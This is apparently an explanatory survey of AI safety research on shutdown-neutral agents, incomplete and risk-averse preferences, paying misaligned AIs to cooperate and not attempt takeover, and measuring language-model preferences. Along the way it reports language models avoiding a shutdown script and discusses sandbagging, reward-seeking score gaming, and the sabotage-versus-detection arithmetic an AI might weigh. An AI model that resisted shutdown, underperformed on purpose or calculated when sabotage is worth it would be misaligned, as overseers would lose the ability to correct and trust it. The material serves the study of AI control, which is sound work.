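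In another 500 questions, as in the legal summary, the model could accept lower scores at both lengths in exchange for a better chance of running longer. The researchers added 300 questions in which making this trade raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models made the trade.

| Model | Trained on scores | Trained with DReST | Small gain, trained on scores | Small gain, trained with DReST |
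|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST made every model less willing to pay, although its training had never included gambles. But on the main test the models paid in at least about two thirds of their answers, whereas an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have paid. Much of what they learned therefore looks like a habit of randomising when they choose a length directly, and only part of it carried over to gambles, where a real lack of preference would matter.

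That part doesn't seem to be just noise. Extra randomness can push a share towards 50 per cent but not past it, and two models fell below 50 per cent on the small-gain questions. The models also still made sensible choices in other cases. They nearly always changed the odds when doing so came with better work, and they almost never accepted a loss to be shut down sooner. However, the researchers wrote the small-gain questions after noticing that DReST had its largest effect when the gain was low. Every question also included an instruction to consider what the model actually wanted instead of only doing the arithmetic, and the shares might be different without that instruction.

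An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a stronger effect in two smaller models. DReST lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in one and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and having the models reason briefly before answering.

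### Can someone exploit an agent with incomplete preferences?

A traditional objection is that incomplete preferences let others lead an agent into a loss. Suppose the robot starts with a short shift of 5 deliveries. Someone offers to swap it for a long shift of 9, and since the robot has no preference, it may accept. They then offer a short shift of 4 in exchange for the long one, and the robot may accept again, ending with a shift it considers worse than the one it started with. If it tosses a coin at each offer, this happens one time in four, and a patient trader could repeat the trick until no deliveries were left. An indifferent robot would refuse the second swap, because it would consider the long shift exactly as good as the short shift of 5.

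One reply is that the robot can also follow a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After turning down 5 deliveries in a short shift, it would refuse 4. If it knew about both offers in advance, it could also compare the possible final results and rule out any plan that ended with 4.

The rule works, but the robot has to remember past offers, so its choices depend on its history. Anyone who saw only its refusal of the second swap would think it preferred long shifts. This shows that an agent can have incomplete preferences without choosing randomly every time it faces the same two options, and the dependence on history doesn't make those preferences irrational.

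### The cost of not caring how long it runs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much for safety. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for not paying or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. An agent makes a similar mistake if it does its best for each length of time it might run before shutdown, without considering that it could change that length.

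In a grid where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, an ordinary agent learns to press it. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 1,000, the neutral agent averages 500.5. It still counts as perfectly useful, because usefulness is measured by comparing each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad concludes that the loss can be arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins, but with two possible run lengths, a perfectly neutral and useful agent always gets at least half of the best agent's coins on average, though with ten lengths it might get only a tenth.

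Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday sense of the word. They chose it because an agent that maximised coins would have to prefer longer runs. They also expect deployed agents to be uncertain about when they will be shut down, and Neutrality+ would apply in that case. An agent that followed it would keep working instead of choosing at random whether to stop.

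A robot trained to have no preference about when it is shut down could still miss many deliveries. Suppose a flat battery counts as shutdown, and the robot makes 20 deliveries in a short shift or 40 in a long one. Recharging takes as long as one delivery and raises the chance of a long shift from 10 to 90 per cent. The expected number of deliveries would rise from 22 to 37, but the robot won't recharge, because it would make one fewer delivery in a shift of either length. Hospital staff could plug it in themselves, or the designers could decide that only an operator's command counts as shutdown. Either way, people would need to find such cases in advance.

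Whether this training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for expecting resistance in a catastrophe leave out important assumptions. An agent may prefer to keep working and also prefer to stop when someone asks it to, just as his dog wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it on command. A request to stop is also evidence that something is going wrong, which should matter to an agent that cares about the result.

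He finds the experiments inconclusive too. In one study of thirteen language models, the three most capable kept solving problems after a warning that continuing would trigger a shutdown script, and avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent in one model and 2 per cent in another, but only to 72 per cent in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

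Thorstad's dog obeys because it cares about its owner's wishes. Thornley's proposal is a backup for agents that don't care about people's wishes, or whose idea of a good result is badly wrong. The proposal may not be worth its drawbacks if such agents are unlikely, but if they are likely, telling one more clearly to stop won't help, since it has no reason to obey.

### Would the training carry over to more capable agents?

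A backup is useful only if it is easier to achieve than good goals, and Thornley and colleagues think this one might be. The time at which an agent stops is easy to observe, so developers can reward the right behaviour accurately, and that behaviour is simple compared with everything that people value. An agent may still not learn it reliably, and as with a trained aversion to risk, its behaviour in small choices may not predict its behaviour in large ones. The language models only answered questions about imaginary shutdowns, and did not carry out long tasks in which staying on would help them succeed.

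DReST also depends on the agent not knowing what it chose before. An agent that kept notes or found a record of its earlier rounds could earn more by deliberately switching lengths. It would then learn to do that instead of learning to have no preference.

An agent that is neutral about its own shutdown could still create other agents, which might not be neutral. One answer is that the easiest way for it to make another agent is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. A neutral agent would also not go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing if the only benefit was a better chance of staying on, so people would be more likely to notice it.

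### Caring about only part of the world

An agent can also lack preferences about most of the world because its goal covers only a small part of it. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a ranking of gambles over sequences of observations and actions. A chess program that observes only the board and chooses only among legal moves can have a complete ranking of these sequences that doesn't cover the opponent's health or the price of bread. It can trade a pawn for an attack at a consistent rate, and nobody could exploit it through a series of offers within the game.

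The effect of giving a game-playing agent more options depends on how its concern is limited. An agent that wants to win the game and is indifferent to everything else will use any available means to win. If it could win 60 per cent of the time by legal play and 95 per cent by tampering with the opponent's clock, it would tamper. An agent that ranks only legal moves would pick the best of these and win 60 per cent of the time, because tampering is not among the options it compares.

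Both agents are coherent. Coherence arguments rule out patterns such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but they don't require an agent to consider every physically possible action. Many people, for example, play chess without ever considering whether to steal the opponent's queen.

Training may not determine which kind of agent develops. If the program could make only legal moves in training, both kinds would have earned the same reward, like the robot that wanted parcels delivered and the robot that wanted the button pressed. If training had also let the program edit the file that stores the position, and rewarded every win, it would have favoured the agent that edits the file.

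Chess is an easy case because its rules list the legal moves. An AI that has to make a company's software faster may need to install programs, read other people's code and ask for more computing power, and nobody has a complete list of the acceptable ways to do that. Its designers would have to decide which actions to include, giving the AI enough options to do the job without allowing the equivalent of tampering with the chess clock.

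## Agents for which more resources matter less and less

Designers could limit how much an agent wants instead of restricting which actions it considers, but this doesn't always limit the agent's effort. An agent that wants only 100 paperclips may still put unlimited effort into getting them, even though it sounds harmless because a 101st is worth nothing to it.

### An agent that wants a hundred paperclips

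Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least 100 paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that at least 100 exist. Once it has made 100, it might still have miscounted. Say the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10, and each recount divides that chance by 10. The first recount adds 0.09 to the agent's expected utility, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. These gains shrink but never reach zero. If effort is free, the agent always has a reason to count again, and also to build better scales and guard the paperclips against theft.

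Even a small penalty for effort can stop the recounts. If each recount lowers utility by 0.001 units, the agent stops after two, and if each lowers it by a billionth of a unit, the agent stops after eight. But the same penalty may not prevent drastic actions. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people will take the paperclips away, and the agent could remove this risk by seizing the factory, with a penalty of 0.001. Removing the risk gains 0.01, which is more than the penalty, so the agent seizes the factory.

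Another idea is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success would recount once and stop. But seizing the factory also meets this standard, so the agent might do that if it considered that plan first. Training for reward also works against satisficing. If every episode that ends with 100 paperclips earns a reward of 1, an agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has a higher expected return than one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so training favours the agent that keeps checking.

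An agent with a limited goal will settle for much less in a bargain. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the factory and will end up with nothing if it fails. If people promise it 100 paperclips, and it thinks they will probably keep their word, it accepts. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might refuse anything less than half of everything the factory will ever make.

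### The price of cooperation

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill base a safety proposal on this difference in price. They want developers to train AIs to value each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, less than the last, which would make the AIs risk-averse. Developers would still try to give the AIs good goals. If that failed, people could pay the AIs to cooperate rather than try to take over.

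If an AI is not risk-averse, people might have to offer it an enormous share of resources to dissuade it from trying to take over. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, can make the same number from every unit of resources, and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe. The AI might not believe such an offer, and if people did hand over that share, the AI could use it to take the rest.

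Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers aim for the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. Utility is 0 when the AI has nothing, and it rises towards 1 without reaching it. Suppose a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one gives it practically unlimited wealth. With a 50 per cent chance of success, trying to take over has an expected utility of 0.5.

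People offer the AI $x$ dollars to cooperate, and the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-\alpha x}) > 0.5$$

This requires $e^{-\alpha x}$ to be below $0.01/0.51 = 1/51$, so $x$ must exceed $(\ln 51)/\alpha$. Since $\ln 51$ is about 3.93, the payment is about \$393 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and \$3.93 million at $\alpha = 0.000001$. Thornley and MacAskill round these up to \$394 and \$3.94 million.

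In general, if the AI gives payment a probability of $p$ and a successful takeover a probability of $s$, the payment must exceed

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-s}$$

| Chance of payment | Chance of takeover | Payment at $\alpha = 0.01$ | Payment at $\alpha = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | \$393 | \$3.93 million |
| 90% | 50% | \$81 | \$0.81 million |
| 99% | 90% | \$240 | \$2.40 million |
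| 99% | 98.9% | \$690 | \$6.90 million |
| 99% | 99% or more | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

The size of the universe doesn't appear in the formula. Once the AI's utility is close to its ceiling, a larger prize adds almost nothing, so the comparison depends mainly on the two probabilities.

If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, \$394 is worth as much to it as a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day. At that wage, an AI that writes 100 tokens a second would earn about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. The larger sum works out to about \$1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum when the minimum is small, in case developers have misjudged how risk-averse or trusting the AI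 is. They would also pay every running copy of the AI, because one copy may not care what another receives.

Economists call this kind of preference constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the agent's wealth doesn't affect which gambles it accepts. An extra \$1,000 multiplies $e^{-\alpha w}$ by the same factor in every outcome, so the AI ranks its options as before. An AI that has saved its wages is therefore no more willing to gamble on a takeover than one that has nothing.

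At $\alpha = 0.01$, the AI is cautious even about small sums. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a coin toss for \$100 is worth about \$38 to it, so it would rather have \$40 for certain. At $\alpha = 0.000001$, it values a coin toss for \$2,001 at about \$1,000, almost the average prize. It becomes noticeably cautious only when the stakes are far higher.

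### Where the bargain fails

Making an AI more risk-averse can make it less safe. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of \$394 or steal \$10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. At $\alpha = 0.01$, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. At $\alpha = 1$, even \$10 gives almost the maximum utility, so stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 and cooperating 0.51. The AI starts to prefer theft when $\alpha$ rises above about 0.07. Raising the payment would not help, because the AI already values \$394 almost as highly as any larger sum. People would have to make the payment more certain or the theft more likely to fail.

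The bargain also fails when an AI is nearly sure that it can take over. If it puts its chance of taking over at 99.5 per cent and its chance of being paid at 99 per cent, no offer is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that people can first make deals with less powerful AIs, including earlier versions of the same AI that suspect an apparent opportunity to take over is a test. People could pay these AIs to reveal that their goals are bad, find security flaws and help to make later AIs safe.

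Critics worry that risk aversion would only postpone takeover attempts until they were more likely to succeed. A risk-neutral AI might try early and fail, and its failure could convince governments of the danger more effectively than a deal made in a laboratory. The reply is that the early attempt would carry a real risk of succeeding, and that people might also get fairly clear evidence from a risk-averse AI. For example, they could give it \$100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, say that they will consider it misaligned if it does anything else, and see what it does.

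If a small wage from its developers can sway an AI, a hostile government or another AI might try to outbid them. But a risk-averse AI responds more to how reliable an offer is than to how large it is. It would prefer a 51 per cent chance of \$394 from its developers to a 50 per cent chance of the universe from a stranger. Developers can build a record of paying, while a stranger's offer may be a trap. The developers would lose this advantage if they broke their promises or the stranger proved more reliable.

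### Whether the AI would still work hard

Thornley and MacAskill reject the objection that an AI with diminishing returns will stop working once it has enough money. They argue that it reads too much into utility. At $\alpha = 0.01$, going from \$10 to \$11 adds far more utility than going from \$1,000 to \$1,001. This means only that the AI prefers a coin toss between \$11 and \$1,000 to one between \$10 and \$1,001. We can't infer from it how hard the AI will work for a dollar.

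The reply succeeds if effort doesn't reduce the AI's utility, as with the agent that keeps recounting its paperclips. The objection applies again if effort does reduce it. The eleventh dollar adds about 0.009 to utility, and the 1,001st adds about 0.0000005. If the effort of earning a dollar reduced utility by a millionth of a unit, the AI would work for the eleventh dollar but not the 1,001st. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to work equally hard at any level of wealth. That would keep them useful, but it would also remove a reason for them to stop working.

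Developers may also want an AI to take sensible risks with other people's money. Hedge funds want the same from their traders, who are usually cautious about their own wealth, so they design bonuses to make traders less cautious with the fund's money. Thornley and MacAskill think developers could do the same for AIs.

They add that payment could make a misaligned AI more useful. Such an AI might deliberately underperform ("sandbag") if good work would reduce its chance of taking over. Suppose solving a safety problem would cut this chance from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would need almost 2 per cent of the universe to make the work worthwhile, while at $\alpha = 0.01$, \$1.99 would be enough.

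The problem is harder when people cannot tell good work from bad. One critic argued that if people pay for safety plans they like, the AI will write plans that please them. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying part of the payment until people can judge the work. If the AI expects to wait five years and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the \$394 becomes about \$633. Thornley replied to the critic by proposing a basic wage, paid whether or not people adopted the plan, as long as nobody caught the AI doing anything suspicious. The later payment would be a bonus for good advice. The AI would then have an incentive to help people survive and later approve of its work, but only if it trusted them to pay long after they needed its help.

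### A ceiling without a floor

CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower limit. Suppose an AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, and $w$ in the formula stands for the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, instead of wealth. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. A one-in-100-million chance of that outcome lowers expected utility by about 4.9, while any number of blue paperclips can add at most 1. The AI would therefore give up an almost certain chance of a huge number of blue paperclips to avoid this risk.

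Thornley and MacAskill argue that payment can deter such an AI from trying to take over the world to prevent a catastrophe, because reducing a disaster is nearly as valuable to it as preventing one. They suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Trying to take over has a 50 per cent chance of success, so it leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the AI cooperates, the chance of disaster stays at 20 per cent, but in 51 per cent of those cases it receives \$394 and makes 394 blue paperclips. These offset about a fifth of the red ones, which makes the disaster about 98 per cent less bad on the AI's scale. Cooperating is then as bad as a 9.998 per cent chance of the full disaster, slightly better than the 10 per cent chance if it tries to take over.

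The margin is this narrow because the example uses the smallest payment that works, and a larger one would widen it. The example also assumes that money can make up for part of the disaster. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI that cared about human welfare and was risk-averse about it might drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of an even worse fate. They advise developers not to combine this curve with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare, and think it fits better with following instructions within limits.

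### Could an AI reason its way out?

To most people, it looks foolish to prefer a 51 per cent chance of \$394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, and a sophisticated AI might come to agree. Thornley and MacAskill answer that CARA preferences have none of the inconsistencies that usually give an agent a reason to change its preferences. CARA preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so nobody can lead the agent into a sure loss through a series of trades.

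CARA also avoids a difficulty with repeated gambles. Many people would refuse one coin toss that wins \$200 or loses \$100 but accept a hundred of them, because they are very unlikely to lose money overall. Someone who notices this may decide to accept each toss after all. A CARA agent with no wealth refuses a gamble $X$ when the average of $e^{-\alpha X}$ is above 1. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the average for this coin toss is 1.43. The averages of independent tosses multiply, so the average for a hundred tosses is $1.43^{100}$, far above 1, and the agent refuses the series too. For the same reason, many copies of the agent would not agree to take such gambles together.

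This removes one way an AI could argue itself into taking risks. But consistent preferences can still change, and a real AI could only approximate the curve. It might also have learned risk aversion as a shallow habit, which it could abandon in an unfamiliar situation without any argument.

One critic raised a different worry. An AI that depends on its developers for money faces a small risk every day that they will stop paying, and over many years this could add up to more than the one-time risk of an escape attempt. Thornley replied that at any moment a CARA agent cares mostly about its next \$400 or so. At \$10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days, and an escape attempt would put that money at risk. The reply depends on how strongly the AI wants to avoid losing what it already has, because its utility curve is steep below its present wealth.

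### Rewarding risk aversion

To make an AI risk-averse about money, developers could reward it for risk-averse choices. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying it in real resources, although points would be cheaper, because an AI might be risk-averse about points and still want as many paperclips as possible. If money buys paperclips at a constant rate, an AI that wants as many as possible could be risk-averse about money only if it was irrational or mistaken about the price. Those faults would hurt its performance elsewhere in training, so Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change what the AI wants rather than make it irrational or mistaken.

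They also describe a way to combine risk aversion with ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers keep the reward as it is and pay the AI a sum that depends on the reward. For a task with a single reward $r$ and an AI that starts with no money, the payment is

$$P = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1-\beta r)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale of the payments. The formula makes the AI's utility from the money equal to $\beta r$, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility.

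With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 0.5 brings \$60 and a reward of 1 brings \$230. If the AI must choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and a 45 per cent chance of a reward of 1, training favours the certain reward, because 0.5 is more than the gamble's expected reward of 0.45. This means choosing \$60 over a gamble that pays \$104 on average. The AI can therefore maximise reward while being risk-averse in money. A longer formula that accounts for earlier payments gives the same result for tasks with many steps.

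The method does nothing when the reward has only two possible values, as is common in training reasoning models. Every agent that likes money then wants the best chance of the higher payment. Thornley and MacAskill point out that penalties for long answers already add some variety to the reward, and that developers could let the AI bet on its own success. They haven't tested the method. Because the payment always rises with the reward, training would also favour an AI that wanted reward and ignored the money, like the robot that wanted the engineer to press the button. That AI might show no risk aversion when offered money outside training.

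### From a hundred dollars to astronomical stakes

People cannot safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so any risk aversion it learns from small gambles has to carry over to an enormous one. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, called RiskAverseOOD, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained language models on gambles with prizes of at most \$100, then tested them on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The models chose between a safe "Cooperate" option, with a better chance of a smaller payoff, and a risky option, with a worse chance of a vast one. In the questions, they told the models to treat the impossible dollar amounts as standing for equally large amounts of resources.

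The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, chose the safe option at astronomical stakes.

| Method | What it does | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes questions on which the best options tie | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair | 52% |
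| Activation steering | Adds a pattern to the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. They conclude that risk aversion can carry over to astronomical stakes, but not consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard. Even after the most effective training, the model still made the risky choice about a third of the time.

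The first two methods copy answers, the third learns from comparisons, and the fourth changes the model only while it runs, so none of them is reward maximisation. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to recognise risk-averse reasoning, and it scored such reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 per cent of pairs. A developer could use this model for reinforcement learning, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and the result doesn't show what that training would do.

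There is also a simpler explanation for success at very high stakes. At $\alpha = 0.01$, any prize above \$1,000 is within 0.00005 of the utility ceiling, so when both prizes are that large, the right choice is almost always the more likely one. A model could learn to pick the more likely prize without learning how much risk to accept.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach a broader disposition, and also tested whether models had learned the right degree of caution. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character who values additional resources less but still accepts good bets. A copy of the model that could read the description acted as a teacher. The student wrote its own answers to open-ended problems on topics such as personal finance and charity, and training made its word choices more like the teacher's. The training included no choices between two options with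 stated probabilities, which was the benchmark's format.

They tested four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Both Gemma students nearly matched their teachers on the benchmark, while the two Qwen students improved much less. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the order reversed. The best students on the two Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent across four kinds of changed question, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the benchmark's format. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

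Models trained on the benchmark's format had partly learned the format. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu and asked how to divide a budget, these models often answered in their old template and put everything into the gamble. The new method made the largest Gemma student too cautious on every question close to the point where a CARA agent should be indifferent. It also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to larger, later ones. Describing what kind of agent the model was worked better than giving it rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

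### Satisfying wishes that cost little

Another approach is to leave the AI's wishes as they are and grant the ones that are easy to satisfy. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, Alex Mallen argues that some unintended wishes are dangerous mainly because developers refuse to grant them. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, for example, developers can give it one. If it wants training to reinforce its behaviour, they can train a copy that they never use. This works only if the AI doesn't want to influence the version that developers do use, and doesn't want reward as a means to power.

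To find the right payment, developers first choose a neutral outcome that the AI will get if they catch it misbehaving, such as no payment or an average score. They then look for a payment $S$ that makes the AI indifferent between two offers on a real task:

- it gets $S$ for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- it has a 99 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise gets the neutral outcome.

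If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and we leave out the bonus, indifference means that $S$ gives the AI 99 per cent of the utility of its favourite cheap thing. If that thing is \$1,000, a risk-neutral AI needs \$990, while a CARA agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ needs only about \$460. Developers can use the test to find the payment without knowing the shape of the AI's utility function.

Developers then give the AI $S$ whenever it appears to cooperate. If all its unintended wishes can be satisfied with few resources and it is 95 per cent sure of receiving $S$, it has no reason to attempt a takeover with a chance of success below about 94 per cent. But Mallen warns that an AI might judge uncertainty about its own abilities less well than the odds of a lottery. An overconfident AI could therefore attempt a takeover that was likely to fail.

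Mallen compares such wishes to hunger. Evolution made people care about food for reasons that had nothing to do with morality, yet a hungry person can still be a good one. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure they don't have to. A hungry dog may work harder for a trainer who controls the food and can see the dog. But if the trainer is out of sight and there is food on the floor, a hungry dog is less useful than a fed one. Safety research that people cannot check closely is more like the second case, because an AI that wants a high score may be able to get it without doing the work properly.

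The analogy also shows the main danger, because people who hate their government have more time to organise a rebellion once they are no longer hungry. Suppose 90 per cent of an AI's drives take few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious and harmful. Once developers have satisfied the 90 per cent, the ambitious drives have little competition and determine most of what the AI does.

The drives that need few resources still give the AI a reason to avoid being caught. Suppose these drives have a weight of 0.9, and cooperation satisfies them to 99 per cent. Successful sabotage would add 0.1 through the AI's ambitious goal, while being caught would subtract 0.891. If sabotage succeeds whenever nobody catches the AI, it is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below about 10 per cent. An AI with only the ambitious goal and nothing to lose would attempt sabotage at almost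 any risk. The partly satisfied AI would be more careful, which could also make its sabotage harder to detect.

Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended wishes take few resources to satisfy, which is harder than finding a few that do. Mallen still thinks the risk could be worth taking for some copies of an AI, particularly if they are too weak to take over and people urgently need their help with safety research.

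Commenters on drafts of the proposal disagreed most about its effect on usefulness. Some thought that satisfying an AI would almost certainly make it less useful, while others saw no reason to expect this. An AI that wants a high score may keep repairing a program after its tenth failed test, but might give up sooner if the score were guaranteed. Training has also adjusted the AI's drives to work together, so removing one could disrupt how the rest work. Mallen replies that developers can measure the loss of usefulness before they use the method widely, and that a little more training might reverse it. But this training could also raise the AI's expectations, so that the original reward no longer satisfied it.

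If an AI cheats on tests because it wants a high score, satisfying that want may also let it work from a genuine wish to help. Developers might then drop the bonus altogether, so that the AI no longer has to think about how they will grade it. But an AI that wants only a high score would have little reason to do good work without a bonus.

Satisfying an AI could also hide evidence that something is wrong. People would see fewer natural examples of AIs misbehaving, and developers might dismiss a warning sign as a harmless quirk that they could accommodate. Mallen considers this a real drawback but doesn't think it justifies leaving AIs with a reason to misbehave.

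The hardest part at present is finding out what an AI wants. It may not say, because it doubts that developers will give it what they promise or fears that they will trust it less or retrain it if it admits to an unintended wish. Developers can reduce the doubt by keeping their promises, even in experiments. The fear is harder to remove because developers often do retrain models to get rid of unintended wishes. When Mallen tried a version of the test on Anthropic's Claude, it mostly denied having any preferences of its own.

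## How strongly trained language models prefer things

Researchers can compare what a model says it prefers with what it chooses. Most show the model two outcomes, ask which it prefers, and repeat the question many times. The answers give a ranking and, with some further assumptions, a measure of how strong each preference is. But a model can rank outcomes very consistently and still do no better work when its favourite outcome depends on the quality of that work, so the measured strength of a preference depends on the method researchers use.

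### From choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options. They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

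where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The main difference from the Bradley–Terry model is that each outcome has its own spread, so a model can be steady about one outcome and erratic about another.

Suppose the square root equals 1 for every pair. A model picks 100 planted trees over 10 planted trees 84 per cent of the time, which implies a utility gap of 1. It picks 10 school books over 10 trees in 14 answers out of 20, or 70 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 0.52. If utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, every tenfold increase in trees adds 1. Ten books are therefore worth $10 \times 10^{0.52} \approx 33$ trees, an exchange rate of about 3.3 trees per book.

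The exchange rate between trees and books can change with the quantity. If the model picks 100 books over 10 books 93 per cent of the time, the gap between them is 1.48 units. That puts 100 books 2 units above 10 trees, level with 1,000 trees, so the rate at this quantity is 10 trees per book.

Small samples make the rate imprecise. If the model had chosen the 10 books in 12 answers instead of 14, a book would be worth 1.8 trees, and with 16 answers it would be worth 6.9. The rate also depends on how much the model responds to quantity. If it picked 100 trees over 10 only 54 per cent of the time, a tenfold increase would add just 0.1, and the original 14 answers would make one book worth more than 100,000 trees. The figure would be that high because the number of trees barely affected the model's choices, so it wouldn't necessarily show a strong preference for books.

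An exchange rate does not depend on the arbitrary unit in which utilities are measured. If the model chose more consistently, so that every gap between utilities doubled, the exchange rate would stay the same.

Researchers can also use gambles to measure how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another. They assign the worst of three outcomes a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the model is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.7.

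Researchers can also measure the strength of a model's preference in money. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) defines the price of an inconvenience to a user as the payment at which a model accepts it half the time. The researchers offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000. For pain at half the level the user could tolerate, four models began to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o began at almost €150, and Mixtral always refused.

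### Rankings that become more consistent with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They first looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

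Larger models also came closer to having a single utility scale. The fitted scale predicted more of the held-back choices, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models.

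The exchange rates attracted more attention than the consistency. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

These ratios come from logarithmic curves like those in the example with trees and books, so the same caution applies. A rate of ten to one means the model's preference for one group is as strong as its preference for saving ten times as many people. If saving ten times as many people adds 1 to utility, the model picks the favoured group 84 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal. If it adds only 0.1, the model does so 54 per cent of the time, even though the rate is still ten to one. The researchers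 discarded curves that fitted the data badly, but a flat curve can fit well. The ratios are therefore evidence of a bias, but we cannot tell how strong it is unless we also know how strongly the model prefers saving more people.

### Order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that in close comparisons, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the fitted scale much better at predicting other choices. The researchers conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference when they have to choose.

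That is plausible, but a model that had no ranking of the two outcomes, or had paid no attention to them, could behave the same way. Improving one outcome slightly, as in the test for incomplete preferences, would help to distinguish these cases. Mazeika and colleagues also treat a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete, but an indifferent agent's preferences are complete too.

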